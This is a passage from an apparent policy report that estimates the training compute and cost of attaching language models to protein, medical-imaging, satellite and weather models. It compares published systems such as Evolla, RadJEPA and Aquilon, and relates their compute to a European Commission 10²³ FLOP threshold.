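Real training runs are slower than the formulas suggest. By the rules in the previous section, Prot2Chat and Protein2Text each needed only about 10¹⁹ FLOP, because their adapters shorten the protein and their answers are brief. If the chips had run at 40% of their peak speed, then:

- Prot2Text-V2 would have taken about 280 A100-hours, and it took 464.
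- Protein2Text would have taken about nine H100-hours, and it took 40 to 66.
- Prot2Chat would have taken about 100 hours on its gaming card, and it took 1,600.

The reported times are therefore 2 to 16 times the calculated ones. Small batches are a likely reason. Wang and colleagues processed two examples at a time. The chip has to fetch 8 billion weights from memory for each small batch, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. Academic teams also have little reason to spend weeks tuning code that will run for only a few days.

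The same inefficiency would raise the cost of chips for the small retrofit from $35 to between $60 and $560. That is still far less than the cost of the engineer's time, so labour remains the largest expense in a small budget even at the efficiency of real systems.

### Genome models

The same method works for DNA models. ChatNT (2024) joins the Nucleotide Transformer, a model trained on genomes, to the language model Vicuna, and BioReason (2025) joins a DNA model to a version of Qwen.

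DNA sequences are much longer than proteins. Three letters of DNA specify one amino acid, and a human gene usually contains many thousands more letters that don't code for protein. If each letter had its own position in the language model's input, 12,000 letters would take up 24 times as many positions as a whole protein example in the small budget. An adapter that compresses its input to a fixed length, like the one in Protein2Text, avoids this problem.

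The encoder still has to process the whole stretch, but encoders take little compute to run. The Nucleotide Transformer groups letters in sixes, so 12,000 letters become 2,000 tokens. A frozen encoder with 500 million weights would need 2 × 10¹² FLOP to process them. Training an 8-billion-weight language model on the compressed version, with a short question and answer, takes about three times as much. Adding a language interface to a genome model should therefore take about as much compute as adding one to a protein model, provided that suitable text exists.

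### Where the text comes from

Almost all the text in these systems originally comes from UniProt, the main public database of proteins. Jararweh and colleagues count about 460,000 characterised proteins in it out of 227 million known sequences, roughly one in 500. SwissProt, its expert-reviewed part, had 573,230 entries in the 2022 release that Fei and colleagues used, and 256,690 remained after filtering. About 63% of their training proteins came from bacteria and 18% from animals, because biologists have studied some organisms much more than others.

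Developers have stretched this supply in several ways. The simplest is to put database fields into a fixed template, such as "This protein is located in the following components" followed by a list. Jararweh and colleagues name ProteinGPT (2024) among the earlier systems that relied on templates. Pika, also from 2024, came with 1.97 million questions and answers on 257,000 sequences, or nearly eight per protein. The questions still cover much the same quarter of a million proteins.

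Templates also make a system look better than it is. Jararweh and colleagues scored a blank template, with none of the details filled in, as the answer to a public set of template questions, and it got 66.7 on ROUGE-L. ProtT3, which had been trained on those templates, got 71.4, and Protein2Text, which had not, got only 38.3. But Protein2Text was right more often than ProtT3 about which of three parts of the cell a protein is found in. A specialist classifier that produces no sentences did better than either.

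Scientific papers are another source. For Protein2Text, a program searched a public archive for abstracts that mention a given protein. It then had Llama 3.1 write up to ten questions and answers about the protein from each abstract, with instructions that they make sense to someone who had not read it. A filter removed answers that amounted to "not mentioned in the study".

This produced 209,847 training pairs, but they cover only 5,556 protein sequences, an average of 38 each. The answers average 13 words. Some of the questions are also poor. One is whether a protein is more abundant at high altitude, which depends on the body's response to thin air and can't be determined from the amino acid sequence alone. Another is whether a protein is "a canonical enzyme similar to some other proteins", and the correct answer is no. Training on questions like these teaches the language model to guess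 confidently.

The sample pairs that Jararweh and colleagues print also show signs of careless text processing. The signalling molecule NF-κB appears as "NF3baB" because a cleaning step removed part of the computer code for the Greek letter kappa and left "3ba". A biologist will recognise the name, but a system trained on such text may repeat the mistake to users who won't.

### Why text limits quality more than compute does

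A team with more money could easily have bought more compute than these projects used. Fei and colleagues trained on the same descriptions 24 times in their main stage. With more text, they could have spent the same compute on new proteins.

Increasing the number of weights didn't help Protein2Text either. Performance fell, which Jararweh and colleagues took as a sign that the system needed more data. Doubling the number of lists in the adapter's output from 128 to 256 also made the results worse.

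The effect of the shortage is clearest with unfamiliar proteins. Fei and colleagues grouped their test proteins by how closely they resembled anything in the training set. Prot2Text-V2 scored 11.9 on BLEU-4 in the least similar group and 31.1 in the most similar group they reported. It did better than earlier systems on the unfamiliar proteins, but its descriptions of them were much less reliable than its descriptions of familiar ones. In one example from the low-similarity groups, it correctly described a bacterial protein as an antidote to a toxin but named the wrong toxin.

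A system can also fail when the style of the questions changes. When Wang and colleagues tested Prot2Chat on a second set of protein questions without further training, it scored 2.1 on BLEU-2, slightly below Llama alone at 2.4. Further training on 25,820 examples from that set raised the score to 5.9. Both sets draw on UniProt, so the system was failing partly because of unfamiliar wording, which greatly lowers word-matching scores such as BLEU-2.

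A very large protein model might encode a great deal about proteins that nobody has studied, but a retrofitted language interface would not necessarily be able to express that information, because there is no text about those proteins to train on. This matters to a regulator because the interface may be disappointing at first but could improve quickly if someone produced better text, without any change to the scientific model.

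### Evolla, the most expensive case

In *Decoding the Molecular Language of Proteins with Evolla*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to overcome the shortage by generating text. They extracted 14.8 million facts from 569,000 SwissProt proteins. They then grouped similar sequences in the unreviewed part of UniProt and kept 41.2 million representatives, for which ProTrek, an existing model that matches proteins with text, supplied another 824 million statements. Finally, a language model turned the statements into questions and answers.

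The resulting dataset had 546 million examples containing 150 billion "word tokens". Most earlier datasets had 500,000 to 3 million pairs and fewer than 100 million word tokens, according to Sandakly (2025), *Decoding the Molecular Language of Proteins with Evolla*, a commentary with the same title as the paper. But expert curators had reviewed less than 2% of the statements behind Evolla's examples. The rest are ProTrek's predictions, so Evolla learned to repeat ProTrek's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

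The largest version of Evolla has 80 billion weights. Zhou and colleagues froze both the protein encoder and the language model. They trained a module that compresses each protein to a fixed length, and a set of blocks, inserted between the language model's layers, that feed in the compressed protein. Since the language model is frozen, training takes about 4*P* FLOP per token. One pass through the text therefore costs:

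4 × (8 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹¹) = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP

The new blocks' weights add a few percent. If a "word token" is a whole word, the total could be about a third higher, because language models often split words into smaller pieces. Zhou and colleagues don't state the number of passes on their poster, and each further pass would add the same amount again. The figure also excludes their later training of Evolla on pairs of better and worse answers.

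At 40% of peak speed, 4.8 × 10²² FLOP would take 34,000 H100-hours and cost $92,000. A cluster of 64 H100s would need about three weeks. At the lower efficiency that Fei and colleagues achieved, the cost would be about $155,000. Generating the text would cost a similar amount. At the November 2026 prices in the previous section, 150 billion output tokens would cost $81,000 to $162,000, excluding any charge for input tokens.

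Training Evolla therefore took about 400 times as much compute as training Prot2Text-V2, and nearly 5,000 times as much as training Prot2Chat or Protein2Text. It took 11 times as much as the large retrofit in the previous section and about 18 times as much as the longer training run for the smallest ESM3, but under 5% of the compute used for the largest ESM3. Most of Evolla's training compute comes from the size of the language model and the amount of text, and very little from the protein encoder.

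#### What the extra spending bought

Sandakly reports that Evolla's average score rose with each of four progressively larger datasets, and that Evolla was nearly twice as good at describing protein functions as two general chat models from late 2024. Zhou and colleagues also tested Evolla on enzymes that biologists had only recently characterised. It gave the full official classification number correctly for 41.9% of them, compared with 45.0% for CLEAN, a model that only predicts these numbers. The difference was not statistically significant.

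The laboratory results are better evidence of practical value. Zhou and colleagues asked Evolla about 4,182 predicted proteins from a deep-sea bacterium, and it identified one as a possible enzyme for breaking down PET, the plastic in drink bottles. In the laboratory, the enzyme completely degraded thin PET films within seven days. They also used Evolla to search 14 genomes of Asgard archaea, microbes related to the ancestors of animals and plants, for relatives of a protein that yeast cells need. Four of the proteins it found partly restored normal function in yeast cells that lacked the yeast version.

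These experiments show that a joined system can screen thousands of proteins against a question in plain English and find answers that laboratory tests confirm, which is a real gain for users who can't operate the specialist tools. They don't prove that either finding depended on a language interface, because a biologist could have searched for both with existing tools.

It is less clear how much better Evolla is than a cheap system such as Prot2Text-V2. Fei and colleagues asked two biologists to rate descriptions of nine well-known proteins from 1 to 5 without knowing which system wrote each one. The individual ratings average 3.7 for the 10-billion-weight version of Evolla, 3.2 for Prot2Text-V2, and 3.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general chat model with no protein encoder. The averages printed in the paper for Evolla and Prot2Text-V2, 4.21 and 3.61, don't match these ratings.

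Nine famous proteins are a weak test. Fei and colleagues think that Claude and Evolla had probably encountered these proteins or close relatives in training, and that both could work out a protein's name from its sequence. When Fei and colleagues gave Prot2Text-V2 the name as well as the sequence, its BLEU-4 score rose from 43.3 to 52.5. For well-studied proteins, a retrofit may therefore add little to what a good language model has already learned in training. It can add more for obscure proteins, but these have the least text to learn from.

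Evolla still has that limit despite its half a billion examples. Fajie Yuan, one of its developers, told Sandakly that Evolla has difficulty with proteins whose sequences are less than about 20% to 30% identical to known ones, and that this is probably true of every method.

Once one group has retrofitted a scientific model and published the result, anyone with suitable hardware can use it without training anything. Westlake University's *Evolla* page offers the code, a free online chat service for the 10-billion-weight version and a listing for the 80-billion-weight model. Jararweh and colleagues have released the weights of Protein2Text.

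### Reported and calculated costs

The table gives the costs of the four systems. The examples and hardware come from the developers, and the last two columns are calculated. All prices are based on $2.74 per chip-hour, which overstates the cost of the older A100 and the gaming card.

| System | Training examples (reported) | Hardware and time (reported) | FLOP (calculated) | Chip rental (calculated) |
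|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein2Text | 393,849 descriptions and 209,847 question-answer pairs | 2 H100s, 20 to 33 hours | 1 × 10¹⁹ | $110 to $180 |
| Prot2Text-V2 | 248,312 descriptions | 8 A100s, about 58 hours | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | up to $1,300 |
| Prot2Chat | 404,640 question-answer pairs | RTX 3090, about 1,600 hours | 1 × 10¹⁹ | up to $4,400 |
| Evolla, 80 billion weights | 546 million question-answer pairs | none given | 4.8 × 10²² for one pass | $92,000 |

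None of the four teams reports its total training compute in FLOP. Three report their hardware and training hours, from which an outsider can estimate the total. Evolla's team does not, and Evolla is the only one of the four systems whose training compute comes near the Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

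## Published systems: medical and satellite imaging models

The protein systems borrowed their method from work on photographs. They followed the example of LLaVA, a chat model released in April 2023 that accepts images. A medical version came out two months later. Each took at most 15 hours to train on eight A100s, which would cost a little over $300 at the rental price used above. For newer systems that describe X-rays and CT scans, a final training run costs tens to hundreds of dollars. Much of the paired text comes from radiologists' existing reports. The reports that these systems generate still contain many errors.

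### The two-stage recipe

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, which joins an image encoder called CLIP to the 13-billion-weight version of the language model Vicuna. CLIP divides a picture into a grid of small squares, or patches, and outputs an embedding for each. A picture 224 pixels wide produces 256 embeddings. The adapter that connects CLIP to Vicuna is a single matrix.

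Training had two stages, which many later imaging systems copied:

1. Alignment: the team froze both models and trained only the matrix, on 595,000 pictures with captions. This took four hours.
2. Instruction tuning: the team kept CLIP frozen and trained the matrix and all of Vicuna's weights on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions. Three passes through this data took ten hours.

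GPT-4 wrote the 158,000 examples from captions and lists of the objects in each picture and their positions, without access to the pictures.

The two stages together take 112 A100-hours, which cost about $310. If each example is 500 positions long, as in the small budget, the stages use about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly twice as much as the small retrofit.

*LLaVA-Med* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2023) started from a finished LLaVA with a 7-billion-weight language model and repeated both stages with medical data. Alignment used 600,000 figures and captions from research papers. For instruction tuning, GPT-4 wrote conversations about another 60,000 images, using their captions and sentences that mention them in the papers. The stages took 6.8 and 8 hours on eight A100s, or 118 A100-hours in total, at a cost of about $320. By the same count of positions, the two stages needed about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

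An experiment with LLaVA-Med shows why the second stage is necessary. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to 193 questions about medical images. Each score is a percentage of the score GPT-4 gave its own answers, which it based on the image captions. LLaVA scored 36.1% with no medical training. LLaVA-Med scored 23.3% after the first stage, alignment, and 50.2% after both stages. Li and colleagues attribute the initial drop to the first stage being too narrow, since its only task is to write captions.

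LLaVA-Med was fluent, but not very accurate at first. It got 52% to 61% right on three sets of closed questions, which were mostly yes-or-no, so guessing would get about half. After further training on questions like those in each test, it got 84% to 91%, beating the best specialist system on two of the three sets. On open questions, it scored far below the specialists on two sets (62% against 79%, and 38% against 71%), but the specialists had the easier task of choosing from a list of answers that had appeared in training.

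### Encoders trained with and without text

LLaVA is a poor guide to the cost of retrofitting a purely scientific model, because its image encoder, CLIP, had already learned from text. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned pictures to pull the embedding of each picture towards that of its caption, much like the first stage of Prot2Text-V2. It therefore already grouped pictures by the things people mention in captions, which left less for the adapter to learn. The retrofit budget also excludes the training on those captions. A model like GraphCast has had no such training, so only encoders trained on images alone are a fair comparison.

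*RadJEPA* (Khan, Husain and colleagues, 2026) directly compares chest X-ray encoders trained with and without text. The team trained an encoder with 86 million weights on 839,364 chest X-rays without any text. The encoder saw one region of an X-ray, and a second network had to predict the embeddings of other regions. The team then froze the encoder and trained a two-layer adapter and all 7 billion weights of a smaller Vicuna on 146,909 X-rays with reports. They did the same with a dozen other encoder versions, some of which had learned from text.

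To score the reports, a program looked for 14 labels, such as fluid around the lungs, in each generated report and in the radiologist's original. The F1 score combines the share of findings in the generated reports that are correct with the share of real findings that those reports mention. A perfect score is 100. The average counts every label equally, however rare it is.

| Encoder | Training images | Text in training? | F1, same hospital | F1, other source |
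|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 142 million general images | No | 18.6 | 12.3 |
| CLIP | 400 million general images | Yes | 24.7 | 18.1 |
| BioViL-T | 197,000 chest X-rays | Yes | 28.4 | 20.2 |
| RadJEPA, small training set | 197,000 chest X-rays | No | 31.9 | 26.8 |
| RAD-DINO | 838,000 chest X-rays | No | 32.0 | 26.4 |
| RadJEPA | 839,000 chest X-rays | No | 32.6 | 27.6 |

Among the encoders trained on general images, the one also trained with text did better. But the encoders trained only on X-rays beat every encoder trained with text, including BioViL-T, which was trained on X-rays and their reports. BioViL-T has less than a third as many weights as RadJEPA, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of text. But it shows that a retrofit can succeed without a text-trained encoder when about 150,000 reports are available.

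Training with text may discard useful information. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) points out that chest X-ray reports often omit medical devices or barely mention them. An encoder trained to match such reports gains little from representing a device they leave out. The paper also describes RAD-DINO, Microsoft's image-only encoder, as better than the text-trained alternatives of its time at several tasks, including report generation.

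The RadJEPA retrofit was cheap. If each example uses 400 positions (256 for the image and the rest for text), three passes through the data take about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, that is five H100-hours, or $14. At the lowest efficiency among the protein projects, the training would cost about $230. The same training with RAD-DINO would take nearly four times as much compute, because it produces 1,369 embeddings per X-ray instead of 256.

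An F1 score of 33 is low, and some of the errors are serious. Khan and colleagues checked 200 cases in which the radiologist's report mentioned fluid around the lung or a collapsed lung. In 33 of those cases, RadJEPA's report wrongly ruled out both conditions. Two clinicians also graded 500 of RadJEPA's reports and agreed closely with each other, but they did not compare these reports with those from other systems. The study also cannot show how RadJEPA compares with a radiologist.

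### Compressing three-dimensional scans

A CT scan can contain several hundred images, so it produces far more embeddings than an X-ray. In *Resolution Meets Reduction*, Suprijadi, Stock and colleagues (2026) tested four frozen CT encoders that produce between 640 and 13,824 embeddings per scan in their standard settings, and up to 65,536 at higher resolution. A scan with 13,824 embeddings takes up 28 times as many positions as a protein example in the small budget. At that length, attention also adds more than half to the compute for a language model with two billion weights.

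One remedy is to crop the scan before encoding it. Suprijadi and colleagues used a separate program to find the lungs and remove everything around them, so that the same number of embeddings covered a smaller area in more detail. This kind of cropping improved the F1 score in 19 of 20 comparisons. But it also removes other organs that the radiologist's report describes, which may train the system to produce findings unsupported by the scan.

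The other remedy is to compress the embeddings in the adapter, by averaging neighbouring ones or using trained queries like those in Prot2Chat. With the Primus encoder, the best adapter at 64-fold compression reduced each scan to 216 embeddings. F1 fell from 48.9 to 46.1 on chest scans and from 49.2 to 43.0 on abdominal scans. Starting from a higher-resolution scan helped most with small abnormalities, such as gallstones and kidney cysts.

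Text-trained encoders had no clear advantage here either. Three of the four encoders had learned from images alone. The fourth, Merlin, had learned from about 25,000 abdominal scans with reports. Without compression, the scores were:

| Encoder | Training data | F1, chest | F1, abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primus | 2.2 million scans | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Curia | 200 million single slices | 48.5 | 46.3 |
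| CT-FM | 148,000 scans | 35.6 | 28.2 |
| Merlin | 25,000 scans with reports | 32.0 | 33.2 |

Merlin beat CT-FM only on the abdominal scans, which come from the same collection as Merlin's training data. Primus and Curia were trained on far more images than the other two and have a different internal design, so it isn't clear which difference made them better.

The language model can also benefit from earlier training. Suprijadi and colleagues compared a text-only model with one of the same size that had already learned to use ordinary pictures. They replaced the second model's image encoder with the CT encoder, and the second model still did better than the text-only one in all four comparisons, by 0.6 to 4.1 points. A developer can download a language model with this earlier training for free, whatever kind of encoder it will be connected to.

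The best systems in the study scored 49.5 on chest scans and 50.0 on abdominal scans in the final tests. On chest scans, the reports omitted 53% of the real findings, and 47% of the findings they included were wrong. Suprijadi and colleagues say systems at this level are not ready for use in hospitals.

#### When the language model ignores the scan

Bumgardner, Klusty and colleagues (2026) compressed scans much further in *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression*. Their frozen encoder turns each slice of a chest CT into a single embedding. The adapter divides up to 600 slices into 32 zones from top to bottom and produces one embedding per zone. A three-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, which the team trained with LoRA, receives these embeddings. The encoder's training used no text but included a task of identifying organs.

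Bumgardner and colleagues fixed a bug that disconnected part of the adapter while the system was generating text, which raised F1 from 12.2 to 30.4. The early versions also learned to ignore the scan. About 90% of the words in a typical report describe normal anatomy, so Llama could predict most of the text without using the image. F1 peaked within four passes through the data and then fell to about 15. The team solved this by training first on text that covered only the abnormal findings, which raised the best score from 30.4 to 42.7. They added complete reports in a later phase.

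The finished system scored 42.9. A classifier trained on the same compressed scans, which only ticks findings on a list, scored 46.5, so producing sentences instead of a list lowered the score by a few points. The team also tested whether the reports depended on the scan, using a sample of 304 scans. The system scored only 19.0 on this sample with the patient's own embeddings, 10.4 with blank embeddings, and 11.9 with another patient's embeddings. More than half of the score on this sample therefore came from what Llama had learned about reports in general.

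Restructuring the training text can also improve results substantially without any new data. *Decompose and Describe* (2026) joins a frozen, text-trained CT encoder to a language model with four billion weights. Training on ordinary reports gave an F1 of 15.9 on chest scans. Breaking the same reports down by diagnosis raised it to 39.0, with the same encoder and scans.

### The price of a run and the price of a search

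The table compares the final training runs. The prices for LLaVA, LLaVA-Med and the CT study are based on reported hours. The other two are calculated, and their ranges assume efficiencies from 40% of peak speed down to the lowest among the protein projects.

| System | Encoder trained with text? | Paired examples | FLOP (calculated) | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Yes | 595,000 captions, 158,000 instructions | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | $310 |
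| LLaVA-Med | Yes | 600,000 captions, 60,000 conversations | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | $320 |
| RadJEPA with Vicuna | No | 146,909 reports | 7 × 10¹⁸ | $14 to $230 |
| Suprijadi and colleagues, longest run | No | about 20,000 reports | about 10²⁰ | $660 |
| Bumgardner and colleagues, text-writing phases | No | about 46,400 scans | 4 × 10¹⁸ | $7 to $120 |

The longest run in the CT study took 240 H100-hours because it passed all 13,824 embeddings to the language model. Bumgardner and colleagues passed only 32 to theirs, so it needed very little compute even though the scans were just as large. Compressing the embeddings reduces training compute, but the compression takes work to design.

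The CT study also reports the total compute used across its experiments, which is rare. Suprijadi and colleagues used about 60,000 A100-hours and 6,000 H100-hours, which would cost up to $181,000, or 275 times as much as their longest run. They were comparing designs systematically and ran most versions three times, so a developer who wanted one working system would need far less compute.

Medical encoders are also much smaller than the models a compute limit would cover. One pass through RadJEPA's 839,364 training images takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a thousand passes would use about a thousandth of the European Commission's 10²³ threshold. The retrofit took as much compute as 67 of those passes. A developer with an encoder this small would not need an output-modality exemption from a training limit. These systems show how to attach language to an image model and how well it works, but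 they provide little evidence about the very large scientific models for which the exemption would matter.

### Pathology slides

A pathology slide is a thin slice of tissue that a scanner turns into an image, which can have billions of pixels. Developers cut the image into patches, run an encoder on each one and compress the results. *CLASP* (2026) compares two ways of passing a slide to a language model with 7 billion weights. The first gives each patch its own position, or about 3,200 positions per slide. The second turns a single embedding that summarises the whole slide into four positions.

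Neither worked well with the 792 breast-cancer reports available for training. As a control, the researchers trained the same language model on the reports without any images. It wrote the same report for all 92 test patients, and that report matched the BLEU-4 scores of the versions that received the slides, so the systems had learned what a typical report looks like but very little about how to read a slide.

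More compute would not have fixed this, because one pass through 792 examples takes only about five minutes on an H100, even with 3,200 positions per slide. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation* (2026) lists the lack of standardised paired datasets among the field's main weaknesses. The shortage also affects testing. *CLASP* leaves out the slide-reading language models released by other groups because their training data included the test reports.

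Both of the encoders in that comparison had learned from text. *Automated Histopathology Report Generation via Pyramidal Feature Extraction* (Halici, Cebeci and colleagues, 2026) instead uses UNI, which had learned from slide images alone. The system keeps UNI frozen and connects it to a small six-layer text decoder, so it does not draw on the knowledge in a large language model. In an unusual last step, a program compares the generated report with a collection of real ones and, if it finds a close match, outputs the real report instead. This makes the wording more reliable, but the substituted report was written about a different patient.

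### Satellite images

*Foundation Models in Remote Sensing* (2026), a survey, describes the same basic design for satellite images. The main complication is that many satellites record light at other wavelengths, such as infrared, as well as the red, green and blue of an ordinary photograph. An encoder for photographs has no input for these extra bands.

*Earth-OneVision* (2026) avoids this problem by changing the data. It uses SigLIP-2, a text-trained encoder with 300 million weights, and sorts the extra bands into groups of three that the encoder can process as the colours of a picture. The adapter merges each square of four neighbouring embeddings into one before passing them to Qwen3, so a square image that produces 4,096 embeddings would take up 1,024 positions. The system accepts six kinds of input, including radar, infrared and video.

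Text is scarcer for satellite images than for medical ones, since nobody routinely writes a report on each satellite image. The developers of Spectral-LLaVA, which connects multispectral images to a language model, had to assemble their own set of instructions and answers. *A Vision-Language Framework for Multispectral Scene Representation Using Language-Grounded Features* (2025) describes Spectral-LLaVA as the first system of its kind, to the best of its developers' knowledge.

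*Earth-OneVision* is weak evidence about retrofitting a scientific model, because its encoder was developed for ordinary pictures and had already learned from text. But it shows that a developer may not need a scientific model to build a language interface to scientific data. If the data can be represented as a picture, a developer can adapt an existing image-and-language system to read it, and an exemption for specialist satellite models would not affect that project.

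## Published systems: weather models

Most systems that describe the weather in words first turn weather maps into pictures, which discards much of the data. Few teams have connected a language model directly to a weather model, and the results so far are weak. Training costs are about as low as for proteins and scans. The harder problems are finding text that matches the data and checking whether the answers are right.

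### Why weather is harder

Like GraphCast, Aurora takes in millions of numbers at a time. The version in *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate* (2026) uses 138 maps with about 29,000 points each.

Aurora's encoder groups the grid points into two-by-two patches and compresses the vertical levels into four, which leaves about 28,800 embeddings. Passing them all to a language model would use 58 times as many positions as a whole protein example in the small budget.

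Averaging the embeddings reduces their number but loses detail. *From Weather to Enhanced Weathering* (2026) reuses frozen weather models, including Aurora 1.5, to study carbon dioxide removal at particular sites, a task that doesn't involve language. For each site, it joins the embedding of the local grid cell, the average over the nine cells around the site and the global average. These 3,072 numbers could fit into one position in a language model's input, but a storm 500 kilometres from the site would affect only the global average.

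Suitable text is also harder to find. A radiologist's report describes one scan and a curator's note describes one protein, but nobody routinely writes a description of the whole atmosphere every six hours. Forecasters write about particular places, often using information that isn't in the map.

### Aquilon

*Aquilon*, presented at a machine-learning workshop in 2025, is the closest weather equivalent of the protein retrofits. It works in three steps:

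1. A pretrained weather model turns the weather fields into embeddings that contain far fewer numbers than the original maps.
2. A program generates questions and answers for training, from simple look-ups to forecasting and the detection of extreme events.
3. The language model takes in the embeddings together with a question and answers in words.

Generated answers can be more reliable for weather than for proteins, because a program can calculate many of them exactly. *Zephyrus* (Varambally, Fisher and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, describes a test set built this way. The team writes question templates with gaps for details such as the place, the variable and the period. A program fills the gaps at random and calculates the answer from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather based on observations and a physical model. To add variety, a language model extracts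 claims from weather reports, and the team turns these claims into more templates. The language model also writes code to check each claim against ERA5, and people then review the code.

The version of ERA5 they use has a global state every six hours from 1979 to 2022, or about 64,000 states. A developer could generate millions of question-answer pairs from these at almost no cost. An earlier dataset, ClimateIQA, used templates in a similar way. According to *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), it contains 254,040 pairs based on 8,760 maps of wind gusts, or 29 questions per map.

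The weakness of this method is that a short program can already answer most of the questions it produces. No formula gives the correct answer to questions like "What should people in this region worry about tomorrow?", so Varambally and colleagues had to use experts' reports and a database of disasters for those.

Aquilon did not solve weather reasoning. Its abstract says current models "only partially address" it, and calls for better representations of weather and richer training data. Varambally and colleagues say that weather-language models of this kind still do worse than established methods on many important tasks. Compression is one plausible cause, since an embedding that summarises a large area may not preserve the temperature in one town.

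The abstract gives no dataset size, training time or scores, but the cost of a similar system can be estimated. Suppose a developer compresses each state to 256 positions, adds 150 for a question and answer, and trains an adapter for a frozen 8-billion-weight language model on a million pairs. The language model would use 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and running Aurora once on each of the 64,000 states would add at most 5 × 10¹⁸. Together they would take about 13 H100-hours and cost $35, the same as the small protein retrofit. Storing the embeddings is worthwhile here because rerunning Aurora for every question would take several times as much compute as training the adapter.

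### Text from news, warnings and forecasters

Developers who want text written by people have to find it elsewhere. *WeatherQA* (2024) pairs sets of 20 weather images with forecasters' analyses of severe storms. Its fine-tuned system follows LLaVA's design. It passes every image through the same encoder and projection layer, and adapts the language model with LoRA.

*CLLMate* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead extracted weather and climate events from environmental news articles and matched them with weather records, for a total of about 41,000 texts. News articles describe how the weather affected people, which weather maps don't show. But journalists write mostly about events that cause damage in places they cover, so the absence of an article is poor evidence that nothing happened.

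In *MeteorPred*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticise CLLMate and similar projects for reducing the weather to daily averages in the three colour channels of a picture. Their system takes 12 hourly states over China, each with five variables at 37 pressure levels. Its adapter gives more weight to hours when conditions change quickly, to the area around the place in the question, and to the variables and levels that best match the question's wording. Tang and colleagues trained it with a LoRA on eight A800 chips, using official warnings as the text.

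The best version identified the main type of severe weather in 72.4% of multiple-choice questions. In a smaller experiment, the specialised adapter raised this score from 42.7% to 57.2%, so how a system compresses the data strongly affects its accuracy. But no version correctly identified more than 6% of snowstorms, probably because snowstorms made up only 1.7% of the training data. When asked to list severe weather across the whole country, the best version scored 2.1 out of 5.

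These scores also overstate how well the system would forecast. Each input covers the 12 hours after a warning and comes from ERA5, which incorporates later observations. The system therefore recognises severe weather from a record of what happened, while a forecaster has to issue the warning beforehand.

The largest collection of text comes from the US National Weather Service, whose forecasters publish detailed discussions several times a day. Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal (2026), in *SynopticBench*, paired 1,367,041 of these with pictures of forecasts from a physics-based model. They had to remove sentences that mentioned other forecasting models or features too small to see in the pictures, and they also cut everything about days beyond the next two. The set covers only 14,159 separate forecasts, with about 97 discussions of each, so the wording varies much more than the weather it describes.

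### Giving the language model numbers or videos

Some projects avoid embeddings. Dhruv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Prompting and Fine-Tuning for Applying Large Language Models*, tested whether Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, could interpret climate projections for the United States. A separate program found the right grid cell and gave Llama that cell's values as text. Fine-tuning Llama with LoRA on about 100 examples raised its accuracy from 29% to 100%.

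One pass through that many examples takes less than 20 seconds on an H100. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to read a table of climate values and report the units and scenario correctly, but the test set had only about a dozen questions. Llama also never received a map, so the experiment did not test whether it can recognise a pattern across thousands of grid cells.

A project at the UK's Met Office used more of the grid. In *The Promising Potential of Vision Language Models* (2025), Steele, Monti and colleagues trained an Amazon model to write the Shipping Forecast, a sailors' bulletin with a strict format and a small vocabulary. They turned each day's forecast for a sea area into a one- or two-second video, with one frame per hour, and paired about 1,500 videos with past bulletins.

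A LoRA run took 60 to 90 minutes on 32 H100s, or 32 to 48 H100-hours, which would cost $88 to $132. The team trained separate versions for wind, visibility and other parts of the bulletin, so a full set would cost several hundred dollars. Full fine-tuning took 12 to 15 times as long as LoRA, far more than the 1.5 times expected from the arithmetic. Full fine-tuning raised the F1 score for matching words in the wind forecast from 42.7 to 48.6.

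The video system had an average word F1 of 52%. A simpler method, which gave a language model a written summary of the grid, instructions and 21 examples, scored 62% without fine-tuning. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the simpler method used a larger model and its summaries included extra information about the range of likely conditions. Steele and colleagues expect the video method to perform better eventually, since a written summary leaves out much of the data.

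Labour probably cost more than the chips. ZenML's *Automating Weather Forecast Text Generation Using Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Models* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the project, reports that prototyping took four weeks. That is within the two to six weeks estimated above for a small retrofit, but the project's paper has more than a dozen authors, so the total labour may have been much more than one engineer working for four weeks.

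### Training forecasts and text together

*Omni-Weather* (Zhou, Pu and colleagues, 2025) trains one system to produce both weather maps and text. The system predicts the next 12 radar images of a storm from the previous 10, estimates radar images from satellite data, and writes assessments of radar forecasts. Training minimises a weighted sum of the image error and the text error.

Zhou and colleagues built their model from Bagel, an existing model that already handled text and pictures, and an existing radar encoder. The cost therefore excludes most of the language training, as it would for a retrofit. They trained for 20,000 steps on eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, but don't report how long this took. If each step took 2 to 10 seconds, the run would have cost $240 to $1,200 at the H100 price. Training the language ability from scratch would cost far more, since even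 the cheapest language model among the Commission's examples would take $144,000 of compute.

Joint training improved both forecasts and answers to questions about radar images. Zhou and colleagues measured forecasts with the critical success index, which is the number of correct predictions of rain above a set intensity divided by the total of correct predictions, misses and false alarms. Adding the text tasks raised the index from 0.323 to 0.347 on 200 test cases. Adding the image tasks raised accuracy on questions about single radar images from 82.0% to 86.7%. In Calpha, by contrast, connecting a language model did not improve protein folding.

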